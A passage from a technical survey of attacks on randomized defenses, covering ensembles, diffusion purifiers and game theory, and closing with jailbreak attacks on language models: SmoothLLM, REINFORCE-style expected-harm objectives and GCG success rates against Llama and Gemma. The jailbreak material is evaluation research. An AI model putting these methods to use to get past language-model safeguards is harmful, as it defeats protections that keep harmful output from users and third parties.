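Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found this problem in a defense from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). The defense trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on adversarial images made against the first. In their tests, the defense used the first network about 90% of the time. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one architecture, at a budget of 8/255. PGD attacked the ensemble using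 the exact average loss.

| Model | PGD | ARC, the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 45.7% | 42.4% |
| Ensemble | 61.1% | 40.7% |

The ensemble looked 15 points more robust than its first network under PGD, but under ARC it was slightly less robust. Attacking only the first network would have revealed much of the error, because it would have left the ensemble with an accuracy of at most about 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or 51%. Dbouk and Shanbhag confirmed that this attack worked better than averaging when the defender used the first network at least 80% of the time.

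The second network's accuracy falls to 0% when it is attacked directly, so it has no robustness of its own. PGD probably failed because it kept raising this network's already large loss, even though the network is used only a tenth of the time. Once a network is fooled, it has little further effect on the loss of the mean probability. This may be why *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) could break the same defense by averaging probabilities, a result reported in Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). Averaging logits instead of losses made little or no difference in the 2022 tests.

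Random restarts did not help either. Accuracy was 62.80% with one random start and 62.95% with the best of ten. The attack kept the restart with the highest average loss, which is not necessarily the one that fools the ensemble most often.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that PGD on the average loss can miss a perturbation that works. Their proof uses two opposed linear classifiers, like the straight-line version of the one-pixel example, and starts the attack exactly where the gradients cancel. A random start would almost never land there, so the proof shows that the attack isn't guaranteed to succeed but gives little indication of how often it fails.

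### How ARC handles the members one at a time

ARC stands for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers". At each step it goes through the members in turn, starting with the one the defender uses most:

1. Approximate the member by a linear function near the current image, and find the shortest way across its decision boundary.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current step to fool the linear approximation, if the allowed step length permits, then rescale the step to that length.
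3. Keep the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

The last rule uses the actual share of wrong answers instead of a loss, so ARC never stops fooling a member just to raise the average loss. In the one-pixel example, it first moves to r = 1 to fool group A. It then tries r = −1 to fool group B and accepts the move because the accuracy is the same, with half of the draws wrong either way.

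For two-class linear classifiers that all start out correct, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always fools at least one member if any allowed perturbation can. ARC may still miss a perturbation that fools more of them. Perdomo and Singer proved that finding the best perturbation is NP-hard when the number of linear classifiers can grow with the size of the input, though it takes polynomial time for a fixed number. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) define two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality, and show that existing attacks lack at least one of them. ARC's results may therefore still overstate robustness.

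Members of an ensemble can share weaknesses even when their gradients conflict. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to be vulnerable to different perturbations. Each kept about 87% accuracy on images made to fool another. If every perturbation fooled only its target, the ensemble's accuracy would be about two-thirds of 87%, or 58%. PGD on the average loss lowered it to 43.4% and ARC lowered it to 14.9%, so a single perturbation could usually fool two or all three networks.

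The problem is much smaller when every member is robust. In the 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked ensembles of adversarially trained networks with a version of ARC that visits the members in random order. This attack lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 3.5 points more than PGD on the average loss did.

### DiffHammer's selective attack on purifiers

A diffusion purifier has far too many possible draws for an attacker to handle one by one. DiffHammer, the attack by Wang and colleagues, tries to sort them into two groups. The "shared" group is the largest set of draws that one perturbation can fool, and the "unshared" group contains the rest. The attack then concentrates on the shared group, using a method called expectation maximization that alternates between estimating the groups and improving the perturbation. Each step works as follows:

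1. Purify the image N times, normally 10, and compute each loss L_i and its gradient g_i with respect to the purified image. This requires no backpropagation through the purifier.
2. Find one shift Δ that would fool as many draws as possible if the losses were linear, by maximizing the sum of σ(L_i + Δ·g_i). Here σ is an increasing function that turns a loss into a probability of error.
3. Give each draw the weight q_i = σ(L_i + Δ·g_i), so that draws the shift cannot fool count for little.
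4. Combine the gradients using these weights, carry the result back through the purifier, and blend it with the gradient from the previous step.

At r = 0 in the curved one-pixel example, with a logistic σ and a shift of 1, group A would get a weight of 0.99 and group B almost none. A shift of −1 would reverse these weights. The attack has to favor one group, even though the average gradient is zero.

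Carrying the gradients back through the purifier is the slow part. If J_i is the matrix of derivatives of the i-th purified image with respect to the input, the exact calculation requires N backward passes. Gradient grafting replaces them with one, through a single representative purification with the matrix Ĵ:

$$\sum_{i=1}^N q_i J_i^{\top} g_i\;\approx\;\hat J^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^N q_i g_i$$

Wang and colleagues report a roughly tenfold saving, although the attack still has to run all the purifications forward. Grafting makes the gradient somewhat less accurate. When they used the exact sum instead, mean accuracy under attack fell by another 3.5 points for DiffPure and 3.1 for GDMP. Leaving out the purifier's derivatives altogether weakened the attack by 27 points or more.

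### What the failure theorem proves

Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about when EOT fails. It divides the draws into groups A and B, with probabilities P(A) and P(B). Each group's loss, L_A or L_B, is an increasing function of its misclassification rate and reaches its peak at r_A or r_B. The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly concave, which means they curve downward everywhere at least as sharply as parabolas with second derivatives −m_A and −m_B. It concludes that EOT is less effective than attacking one group alone if

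$$\|r_A-r_B\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{8}{m}\max\{P(A)L_A(r_A),\,P(B)L_B(r_B)\},\qquad m=\min\{P(A)m_A,\,P(B)m_B\}$$

In other words, averaging fails if the groups' best perturbations are far apart and each works only in a narrow region. The curved one-pixel example satisfies the condition. Its peaks are 2 apart, so the left side is 4, and with m_A = m_B = 8 and a peak loss of 1, the right side is 1.

However, the proof compares EOT's loss on all draws with the selective attack's loss on only the chosen group. In the curved example, the selective attack's average over all draws is −7, worse than EOT's −3. The selective attack is better there because it fools more draws, but the theorem does not measure how many draws an attack fools.

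The condition can also hold when there is no conflict. Suppose both groups have the same best perturbation, but it fools each of them less than half the time. If L is the log-odds of an error, both peak losses are negative, so the condition holds. Strong concavity is also a doubtful assumption for neural networks, since even cross-entropy on a linear classifier is convex.

### DiffHammer against plain EOT

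The next table shows accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. Plain EOT is PGD with equally weighted draws. LM is a purifier that adjusts the image to make it more likely under a diffusion model.

| Purifier | Mean accuracy, plain EOT | Mean accuracy, DiffHammer | Worst-of-ten, plain EOT | Worst-of-ten, DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 52.7% | 42.5% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| GDMP | 49.4% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 27.5% |
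| LM | 18.0% | 16.2% | 9.4% | 8.0% |

DiffHammer also came close to its best result within about 20 steps, while plain EOT had not matched it on DiffPure or GDMP after 150 steps.

These results do not isolate the benefit of sorting the draws. DiffHammer used AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes, whereas the plain attack used a fixed one, and no ablation by Wang and colleagues weighted all draws equally while keeping everything else the same. Two transfer attacks that do not sort the draws also brought mean accuracy to within four percentage points of the mean accuracy under DiffHammer, both on DiffPure (45.6% and 45.0%) and on GDMP (43.4% and 45.4%).

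Wang and colleagues also found that 46.3% of the images attacked through DiffPure fooled some of the ten draws but not others. They take this as a sign of unshared vulnerabilities, though any image near the decision boundary would also give mixed results. When the attack sorted the gradients into the two groups, the groups differed clearly, which is more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that purification might move a cat image toward different dog breeds, each requiring a different perturbation, but they say they do not fully understand the cause.

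As with the ensembles, adversarial training removed most of the difference between plain EOT and DiffHammer. With one adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, mean accuracy was 53.3% under plain EOT and 53.7% under DiffHammer.

### The comparison with corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison after repairing the gradient code. This time both attacks used AutoAttack, on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

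| Purifier | Attack | Worst-of-ten | Majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Plain EOT | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Plain EOT | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under the majority vote, DiffHammer and plain EOT differ by three images on DiffPure, but on GDMP DiffHammer fails on 22 more images than plain EOT. Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer has no advantage and can make an attack worse. The repaired plain attack also did better on DiffPure than the original DiffHammer, which had left 22.7% robust accuracy under worst-of-ten scoring. Much of the weakness that DiffHammer's designers blamed on averaging therefore came from other faults in the plain attack.

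But DiffHammer broke 18 more images than plain EOT on DiffPure under worst-of-ten scoring. Kassis and colleagues dismiss small differences under this scoring as random variation, but this difference is more than two standard errors, so the evidence for DiffHammer here is about as strong as the evidence against it on GDMP.

The scoring rule may explain the split. An attack that fools 40% of draws almost always succeeds within ten tries but usually fails against a majority vote. Concentrating on the largest vulnerable group can therefore help under worst-of-ten scoring but work poorly against a majority vote. Because the evaluators applied the worst-of-ten rule at every step, lucky errors may also have contributed to DiffHammer's lead.

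Kassis and colleagues also object to a fixed split, arguing that an attacker with accurate gradients can reshape what the purifier produces. Their theorem cannot rule out conflict, because it amounts to the EOT identity, which also holds in the one-pixel example. The case against DiffHammer therefore depends on the experiments, which show that plain EOT is a reasonable default for purifiers once the gradients are computed correctly.

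Their comparison appears to swap two of the older results. It lists the original worst-of-ten accuracy under plain EOT as 36.9% for DiffPure and 31.1% for GDMP, but Wang and colleagues give these figures the other way round. The repaired attack therefore lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about 14 points, not the nearly 20 given in the section on diffusion purification.

None of these experiments tested small ensembles, where PGD with the exact average gradient left accuracy as much as 28 points higher than ARC did. With so few members, an attacker can instead target every combination of them and keep the image that gives the highest expected error rate. This takes three attacks for two classifiers (each one alone and both together), and would take 15 for four members, like the four random filters in *DRIFT*. Computing the exact average over those filters would remove the sampling noise, but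 it would not show whether a perturbation aimed at two or three of them works better.

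## Whether randomness itself makes a classifier harder to attack

Randomness can help a defender only if different draws produce classifiers with different weaknesses, so that no single perturbation fools them all. In theory, a random mixture of such classifiers can resist the best possible attack better than any of its members. With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture, though it may be more complex than any member. Experiments that fix or reveal a defense's noise suggest that randomness contributes a lot to diffusion purification and almost nothing to randomized smoothing.

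### The order of moves

Theorists treat attack and defense as a game. The defender chooses a set of classifiers and a probability for each. The attacker sees these choices and alters the image within the perturbation budget. Only then does the defender draw a classifier f at random and use it to answer. The mixture's adversarial risk is its error rate when the attacker picks the best perturbation x′ for every image x with true label y:

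$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'}\;\Pr_f\big(f(x')\neq y\big)\Big]$$

One minus this risk is the mean accuracy under a perfect attack. This accuracy assumes the attacker gets one try per image, so it doesn't account for the danger that the attacker resubmits an image (see the section on scoring).

If the attacker could wait until a classifier was drawn from the mixture, it would tailor the perturbation to that classifier, and the mixture's risk would be the average of the individual classifiers' risks. An attacker that moves before the draw has to use one perturbation against all of them, so the risk is at most that average. It may still be higher than the risk of the best classifier alone.

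### Two classifiers with different weaknesses

Suppose two classifiers both recognize a picture of a cat. One small perturbation fools the first, a different one fools the second, and no allowed perturbation fools both. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) compares this case to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

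If the defender uses the first classifier with probability q, the attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely and succeeds with probability max(q, 1 − q). This is lowest at q = 1/2. The result also depends on who moves first:

| First move | Reply | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Defender picks one classifier | Attacker fools it | 100% |
| Defender mixes both evenly | Attacker picks either perturbation | 50% |
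| Attacker picks one perturbation | Defender uses the other classifier | 0% |
| Attacker mixes both evenly | Defender uses either classifier | 50% |

When both sides mix evenly, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call this a mixed Nash equilibrium.

A third, deterministic classifier does even better on this picture. It outputs "cat" if at least one of the two classifiers does, and since no perturbation fools both, it is always right. But pictures of dogs become easier to attack, because the attacker needs to make only one of the two classifiers output "cat".

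### When a mixture beats its best member

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define a "matching penny gap" for each image. It is the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In the cat example, the gap for an even mixture is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. They proved that

$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average risk of its members} - \text{average gap}$$

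So a mixture beats its best member if and only if the average gap is larger than the members' average risk minus their lowest risk.

With two classifiers, let their risks be R₁ and R₂, with R₁ the lower, and let g be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both together. The mixture's risk is

$$R(q)=qR_1+(1-q)R_2-g\cdot\min(q,\,1-q)$$

This is a straight line on each side of q = 1/2, so its lowest point is in the middle or at an end. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore concluded that the defender should either mix evenly or use only the better classifier. Mixing evenly is better if g is greater than R₂ − R₁. For example, if the risks are 50% and 60% and g is 20%, an even mixture has a risk of 45%. With the same two risks, mixing does not help if g is 10% or less.

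Adding classifiers helps only if it adds conflict between them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an infinite family of linear classifiers in which the attacker can fool any one but never two at once, so mixing reduces the risk from 100% to 0%. If all the decision boundaries are parallel, however, a perturbation that fools the most robust classifier also fools the others that are vulnerable, so the gap is zero and no mixture beats its best member.

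### A mixture against an attacker who pays for each change

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues proved that a mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier. The proof assumes that:

- There are two classes, and inputs of either class can occur anywhere.
- Each classifier answers with the sign of a continuous function.
- The attacker can move an input by at most ε, and pays a penalty λ between 0 and 1 for every input it moves. Another version charges for the distance moved.

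Under these assumptions, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best replies to each other. The attacker pushes inputs near the decision boundary to the other side. Only inputs of the other class remain in the strip they left, so the defender gains by relabeling that strip, which gives the attacker a new best attack. This result depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker could push every input toward the boundary, and Pinot and colleagues show a case with two classes with bell-shaped distributions in which the defender's best reply is to leave the boundary where it is.

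To build the mixture, the defender starts with any classifier f₁, finds the best attack on it, and finds the classifier f₂ that does best against that attack. The defender uses f₁ with probability α and f₂ otherwise, where α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ. Once the penalties are subtracted, the attacker does strictly worse than against f₁ alone, because attacks on f₁ succeed only a fraction α of the time. Moving an input to fool only f₂ gains at most 1 − α, which is less than the penalty.

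The gain is at most 1 − α and therefore less than the penalty λ, so it approaches zero as λ does. No α satisfies the condition at λ = 0, so the theorem does not cover the standard attacker, who faces no penalty for altering an image. It also does not provide a single mixture that beats every deterministic classifier, because f₂ depends on f₁.

In the experiments, the mixture kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. But the ARC attack from the previous section later erased this advantage, so the original PGD attack was probably too weak.

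### When both sides can randomize

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. They assumed that the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. The error count satisfies both for ordinary neural networks if ties count as errors. They proved that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee by moving first equals, or comes arbitrarily close to, the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by moving first. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore exist, and an exact one exists when there are finitely many classifiers.

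They also showed that an attacker who moves second gains nothing by randomizing. One well-chosen perturbation per image is enough, so producing only one altered image does not weaken an EOT attack.

Even when an equilibrium exists, the defender may not need randomness. In their example, inputs are points on a number line. Half the inputs are at 0 and labeled −1. The other half are split evenly between −1 and +1 and labeled +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of +1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 100%, and an even mixture of the two has a risk of 75%. But a classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of 50%, so the mixture is the best choice only if the defender has to use the first two classifiers.

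On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks. When attacked with a version of APGD adapted to mixtures, they were a little over one point more accurate than a single adversarially trained network, but they took four to twelve times as long to train. On other ensembles of adversarially trained networks, the specialized attack described in the previous section lowered accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points more than PGD did, so it might eliminate the mixtures' one-point gain.

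### The deterministic classifier that does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, a deterministic classifier can match any randomized one. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "cat". For any cutoff α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "cat" exactly when p(x) > α. To attack a picture of a dog, the attacker raises p(x) as far as possible, and the same perturbation is also the best attack on every one of these cutoff classifiers. To attack a picture of a cat, the attacker lowers p(x) instead. For ensembles and for the usual kinds of noise, it follows that

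$$R(\text{randomized})=\int_0^1 R(\text{cutoff }\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

An average cannot be lower than everything it averages, so at least one cutoff does as well as the randomized classifier or better.

In the number-line example, a deterministic classifier with a cutoff below 1/2 answers +1 if either original classifier does, and its risk is 100%. With a cutoff of 1/2 or more, it answers +1 only if both do. That never happens, so it always answers −1 and its risk is 50%. The average of these two risks is 75%, the same as the mixture's risk.

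The deterministic counterpart of a randomized ensemble is a weighted vote, and that of noise added to the input is randomized smoothing with a cutoff that may differ from one half. The theorem does not guarantee that an ordinary majority vote is the right choice. The deterministic version can take more computation, since a vote runs every member of the ensemble for each image while the randomized version runs only one.

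This explains why earlier theorists seemed to disagree about randomness. Some had let the defender use nearly any deterministic classifier, including all the cutoff classifiers. When the defender has a more limited set, a mixture can have lower adversarial risk than any single classifier in it. In one example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. The rule "answer cat if either does" usually has a bent boundary, so a defender limited to linear classifiers usually can't use it. If the defender's set contains every such "either" and "both" combination of its members, mixing finitely many of them gives no advantage.

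### More than two classes

The cutoff argument fails with three or more classes, and the best possible classifier may be random. Suppose three equally common images belong to three different classes, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture one label, so it can protect only one of the three images, and its risk is 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose evenly between the two possible labels for each shared picture, which lowers the risk to 1/2. With only two classes, at least two of the three images would have the same label, which would also be correct for their shared picture.

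This triangle example works only if the perturbation is limited by a measure such as Euclidean length. Under the usual per-pixel limit, if each pair of the three images can be perturbed into a shared picture, then all three can be perturbed into one shared picture, and randomization no longer helps. It can still help with five images arranged in a ring, where only neighbors can be perturbed into a shared picture, by lowering the risk from 60% to 50%.

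In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to identify three conditions on the data that are necessary for randomness to help. They also constructed distributions for which randomness considerably lowers the best achievable risk.

Photographs probably seldom meet such conditions. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can turn two images into the same input only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16/255, which must be rare for pictures of different objects. If no images of different classes are that close, a perfect deterministic classifier exists in principle, so the practical case for randomness depends on the networks people can train.

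### Defenses with fixed noise

One way to measure what randomness contributes is to remove it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for turning a classifier that adds noise into a deterministic one with the same performance. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas and colleagues took the simpler approach of reusing the same noise for every image. They attacked three defenses with and without this change.

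Randomized smoothing was about equally robust with fixed or random noise once it combined at least five noisy copies of the image (the standard method uses 100). This makes sense because a vote over many copies gives nearly the same answer whichever noise patterns the defense draws. Fixing the noise also made almost no difference to a defense that refines noisy images with an energy-based model, even when it used only one copy.

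The results for DiffPure were different. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two, and 88% with three or with fresh noise. Because 67% is about three-quarters of 88%, Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising, not the randomness.

But the attack was far too weak to support that conclusion. DiffPure is about 90% accurate without an attack, so 88% accuracy under attack means the attack hardly worked. The attack used APGD from AutoAttack, which works poorly when the loss is noisy. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, ordinary PGD with 20 steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 69.0% with one draw per step and 56.0% with ten. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, accuracy fell to 48.9%.

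The result with three patterns is another sign of a weak attack. An attacker who knows the patterns can compute the exact average gradient from three gradients, so three patterns should be much easier to attack than noise drawn fresh each time. Lucas and colleagues also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although the standard version adds more noise during denoising. If their code did not fix that noise too, the version with one pattern was still partly random.

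Fixed noise more clearly helps evaluators, because they can check the gradients by brute force. Lucas and colleagues choose a few random directions around an image, test a grid of points along them, and compare the errors they find with those PGD finds in the same directions. They demonstrated this on k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defense with misleading gradients. The grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63% and 20 restarts found 91%. On an undefended network, one PGD run found 92% and ten restarts found all of them. Fresh noise would make such a grid much harder to interpret, since the same point could fool the classifier on one try and fail on the next.

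### Attackers who know the noise

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* goes further and gives the attacker the exact noise that the defense will use. It tests two purifiers on CIFAR-10. The one based on the DDIM method adds noise only at the start, while the one based on DDPM also adds noise during denoising.

The DDIM purifier lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise. The DDPM purifier kept much of its robustness in that case, and lost most of it only when the attacker knew all the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports 16.8% accuracy when the attacker knows all the noise, compared with about 46% in evaluations where the attacker has to average over unknown noise.

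In this test, the attacker acts after the random draw instead of before it. If attacks are perfect, the risk is the average over the individual draws when the attacker knows the noise, and the risk of the mixture when the attacker doesn't. The difference is the average matching penny gap, which is a real benefit to the defender as long as the noise stays secret. In the cat example, accuracy is 0% if the attacker knows the draw and 50% if not, and better gradient estimation would not close that gap.

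Real attacks are imperfect, so the measured difference also includes the failures of the attack on unknown noise. A stronger attack on unknown noise lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.0% to 48.9%, which would reduce any estimate of the benefit of randomness by 20 points. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* calls accuracy with fixed noise "bona fide" robustness and attributes the remainder to gradient masking, in which the defense hides useful gradients. That description is too negative, because part of the remainder may come from a conflict between draws that no attacker could avoid without knowing the noise.

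In the paper's measurements, fresh noise produced about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the input did. When the noise was fixed, purification reduced the average spread of slightly altered images from 1.00 to 0.24. Denoising therefore shrinks perturbations, but it often leaves enough of them to fool the classifier.

An attacker could learn the noise by predicting or stealing the seed of the defense's random number generator. A test with known noise shows how much robustness would remain. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* uses this test to check a new training method, in which the diffusion model learns to remove adversarial perturbations as well as noise. The method raised accuracy with known noise, and also raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.9% to 55.8%.

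### Attackers limited to queries

Randomness also hinders attackers who can only query the model. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen et al.) analyzes how randomness misleads an attacker who tries small random changes and keeps those that seem to lower the model's score for the true class.

Let a be the standard deviation of the real effects of such changes, and b the standard deviation of the error that noise adds to the comparison. If both are normally distributed, the chance of a wrong decision is

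$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\Big(\frac{b}{a\sqrt M}\Big)$$

when the attacker averages M queries for each measurement. With b/a = 3, the chance is 40% for one query, 30% for five and 24% for ten. The theorem by Nguyen and colleagues depends on the same ratio b/a. They found that the ratio rises as the image gets closer to being misclassified, so the noise interferes more as the attack progresses.

They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10. Square and SignHunt search for changes to the image that seem to help the attack, while NES estimates a gradient from the scores of many random nearby images. The next table shows the accuracy of a VGG19 network with noise in its hidden features. Its accuracy without an attack was 94.9%. The range in the first row covers four settings for the size of the squares that Square changes.

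| Total queries | Queries averaged | Square | SignHunt | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 54.9–65.8% | 43.2% | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 53.0% | 27.1% | 94.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46.7% | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 45.5% | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 58.4% | 42.4% | 77.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 23.1% | 17.0% | 86.0% |

For Square and SignHunt, averaging was more useful than extra steps. Without averaging, raising SignHunt's budget from 1,000 queries to 10,000 lowered accuracy by less than one point. Averaging ten queries within the larger budget lowered it by another 25 points. Similarly, averaging ten queries within a fixed budget of 1,000 lowered a ResNet50 network's accuracy against Square from 54.5% to 37.3%.

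Averaging instead weakened NES. With 10,000 queries, NES left 77.9% accuracy without averaging and 86.0% with it. This is probably because NES already combines many noisy scores into each gradient estimate, so repeating queries mostly reduces the number of updates it can make. Square and SignHunt act on individual comparisons, so one misleadingly good measurement can make them accept a bad change, which later steps may not undo. Extra steps can therefore replace averaging for some attacks, as they often do for PGD, but not for Square or SignHunt.

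Even against attacks that used 10,000 queries and averaging, the noisy network kept 17.0% accuracy under SignHunt and 23.1% under Square, while the same network without noise kept less than 1%. But Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged, and they count an attack as successful if that average gives the wrong label. Every adversarial example for the original network therefore still works, and an attacker who can make one using a similar network may not need to search through the noise. They left such transfer attacks for future work.

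## Randomized defenses for language models

A language model usually picks each word of its reply partly at random, so its answers vary even without a defense. Some defenses also randomly alter the user's prompt before the model reads it. Because of this randomness, a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get harmful answers that the model's developers trained it not to give, can fail on one try and work on another. An attacker can search for a prompt that works on average, as EOT does with images, or just send the same prompt many times.

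### Where the randomness enters

The best-known defense of this type is SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted from randomized smoothing:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Generate a reply to every copy.
3. Have a judge, usually a list of refusal phrases or another language model, label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
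4. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies that agree with it.

Many automated attacks add a string of nonsense characters to a request, and Robey and colleagues found that these strings usually stop working when a few characters change.

Changing characters also garbles ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewords each copy, for example by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) garbles each copy and then rewrites it as readable text. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. A defender could also vary the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

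Output sampling makes a language model's replies random even when no one has added a defense. At each position in the reply, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most likely token.

### What changes from images

Noise from a randomized defense harms attacks on language models more than attacks on images. PGD changes pixels by small amounts, so it can correct a step in a noisy direction later. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try, and has to test them by running the model. A bad replacement that looks good by chance stays in the prompt until a later step removes it.

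The goal also differs, because an image classifier's loss changes smoothly with the pixels, while a judge scores finished text. If the attacker holds a sampled reply fixed and changes the prompt slightly, the judge's score stays the same, so its gradient with respect to the prompt is zero. The attacker can instead use how the prompt changes the probability of each reply.

### Expected harm and its gradient

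Let P(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and H(y) the judge's score for that reply, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, define the attacker's objective as the expected harm:

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot|x)}[H(y)]=\sum_y P(y|x)\,H(y)$$

If the judge is accurate and outputs only 0 or 1, J is the probability p that a single reply is harmful. If a defense alters the prompt at random, J also averages over those alterations, as in EOT.

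Because ∇P = P∇log P, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_y H(y)\,\nabla_x P(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot|x)}\big[H(y)\,\nabla_x\log P(y|x)\big]$$

This is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, and it is the second term of Schulman and colleagues' formula from the first section. The first term is zero because the prompt affects the score only through the reply. The attacker samples replies, scores them and averages the product in brackets, without differentiating the judge or the sampling. The attacker can compute the gradient of log P because log P is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, each of which depends smoothly on the vectors that represent the prompt.

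The estimate is unbiased but very noisy when harm is rare. At p = 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 sampled replies is harmful, and the estimate is then exactly zero. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every score. This adds no bias, because the average of ∇log P is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. To see the effect on noise, suppose that one coordinate of ∇log P has variance τ² and is almost unrelated to whether the reply is harmful. With a 0-or-1 judge, each sample then has a variance of about

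$$\mathbb{E}[(H-b)^2]\,\tau^2=\big(p(1-p)+(p-b)^2\big)\,\tau^2$$

The best baseline is b = p, which reduces the variance from pτ² to p(1 − p)τ². This is a tenfold reduction at p = 90% but only a 1% reduction at p = 1%, so a baseline helps least against models that rarely give harmful replies.

Geisler and colleagues use the average score of the other sampled replies as the baseline for each one:

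$$\hat g=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\Big[H(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}H(y_j)\Big]\nabla_x\log P(y_i|x)$$

If all the scores are equal, this estimate is zero. With four independent replies at p = 1%, the estimate is zero 96% of the time. Their attack uses at most four replies per step, and only one is a random draw. The others are selected for being likely or harmful, which reduces the noise but biases the gradient. On Llama 3 8B, adding the random reply to a standard attack raised its success rate only from 35% to 36%, while using the full set of replies raised it to 73%. The gain therefore came mostly from the selected replies, not from a better estimate of the average.

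### The likelihood of one fixed reply

The standard attack in that comparison maximizes the probability of one fixed opening, in which the model agrees to help. This avoids sampling noise but optimizes the wrong objective. In one example from Geisler and colleagues, the model had more than a 60% chance of starting with the chosen opening, yet went on to give a harmless answer. The objective also gives no weight to harmful replies that start differently, and averaging more samples cannot correct either problem.

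The next table compares the two objectives on 200 harmful requests. Both attacks use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for tokens to add to the request.

| Model | Fixed reply | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The attack success rate rose from 2% to 23% against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense that trains the model to break off harmful replies. The paper's headline figure of 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model.

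The same judge guided the expected-harm attack and scored its results, so some successes may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. But Geisler and colleagues also tested a PGD-based attack that used a different judge during the search, and the new objective still raised success on all five models, although by only five points on Llama 2. They scored only the greedy reply to each final prompt, so they did not measure the expected harm that the attack was meant to raise.

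### How SmoothLLM held up

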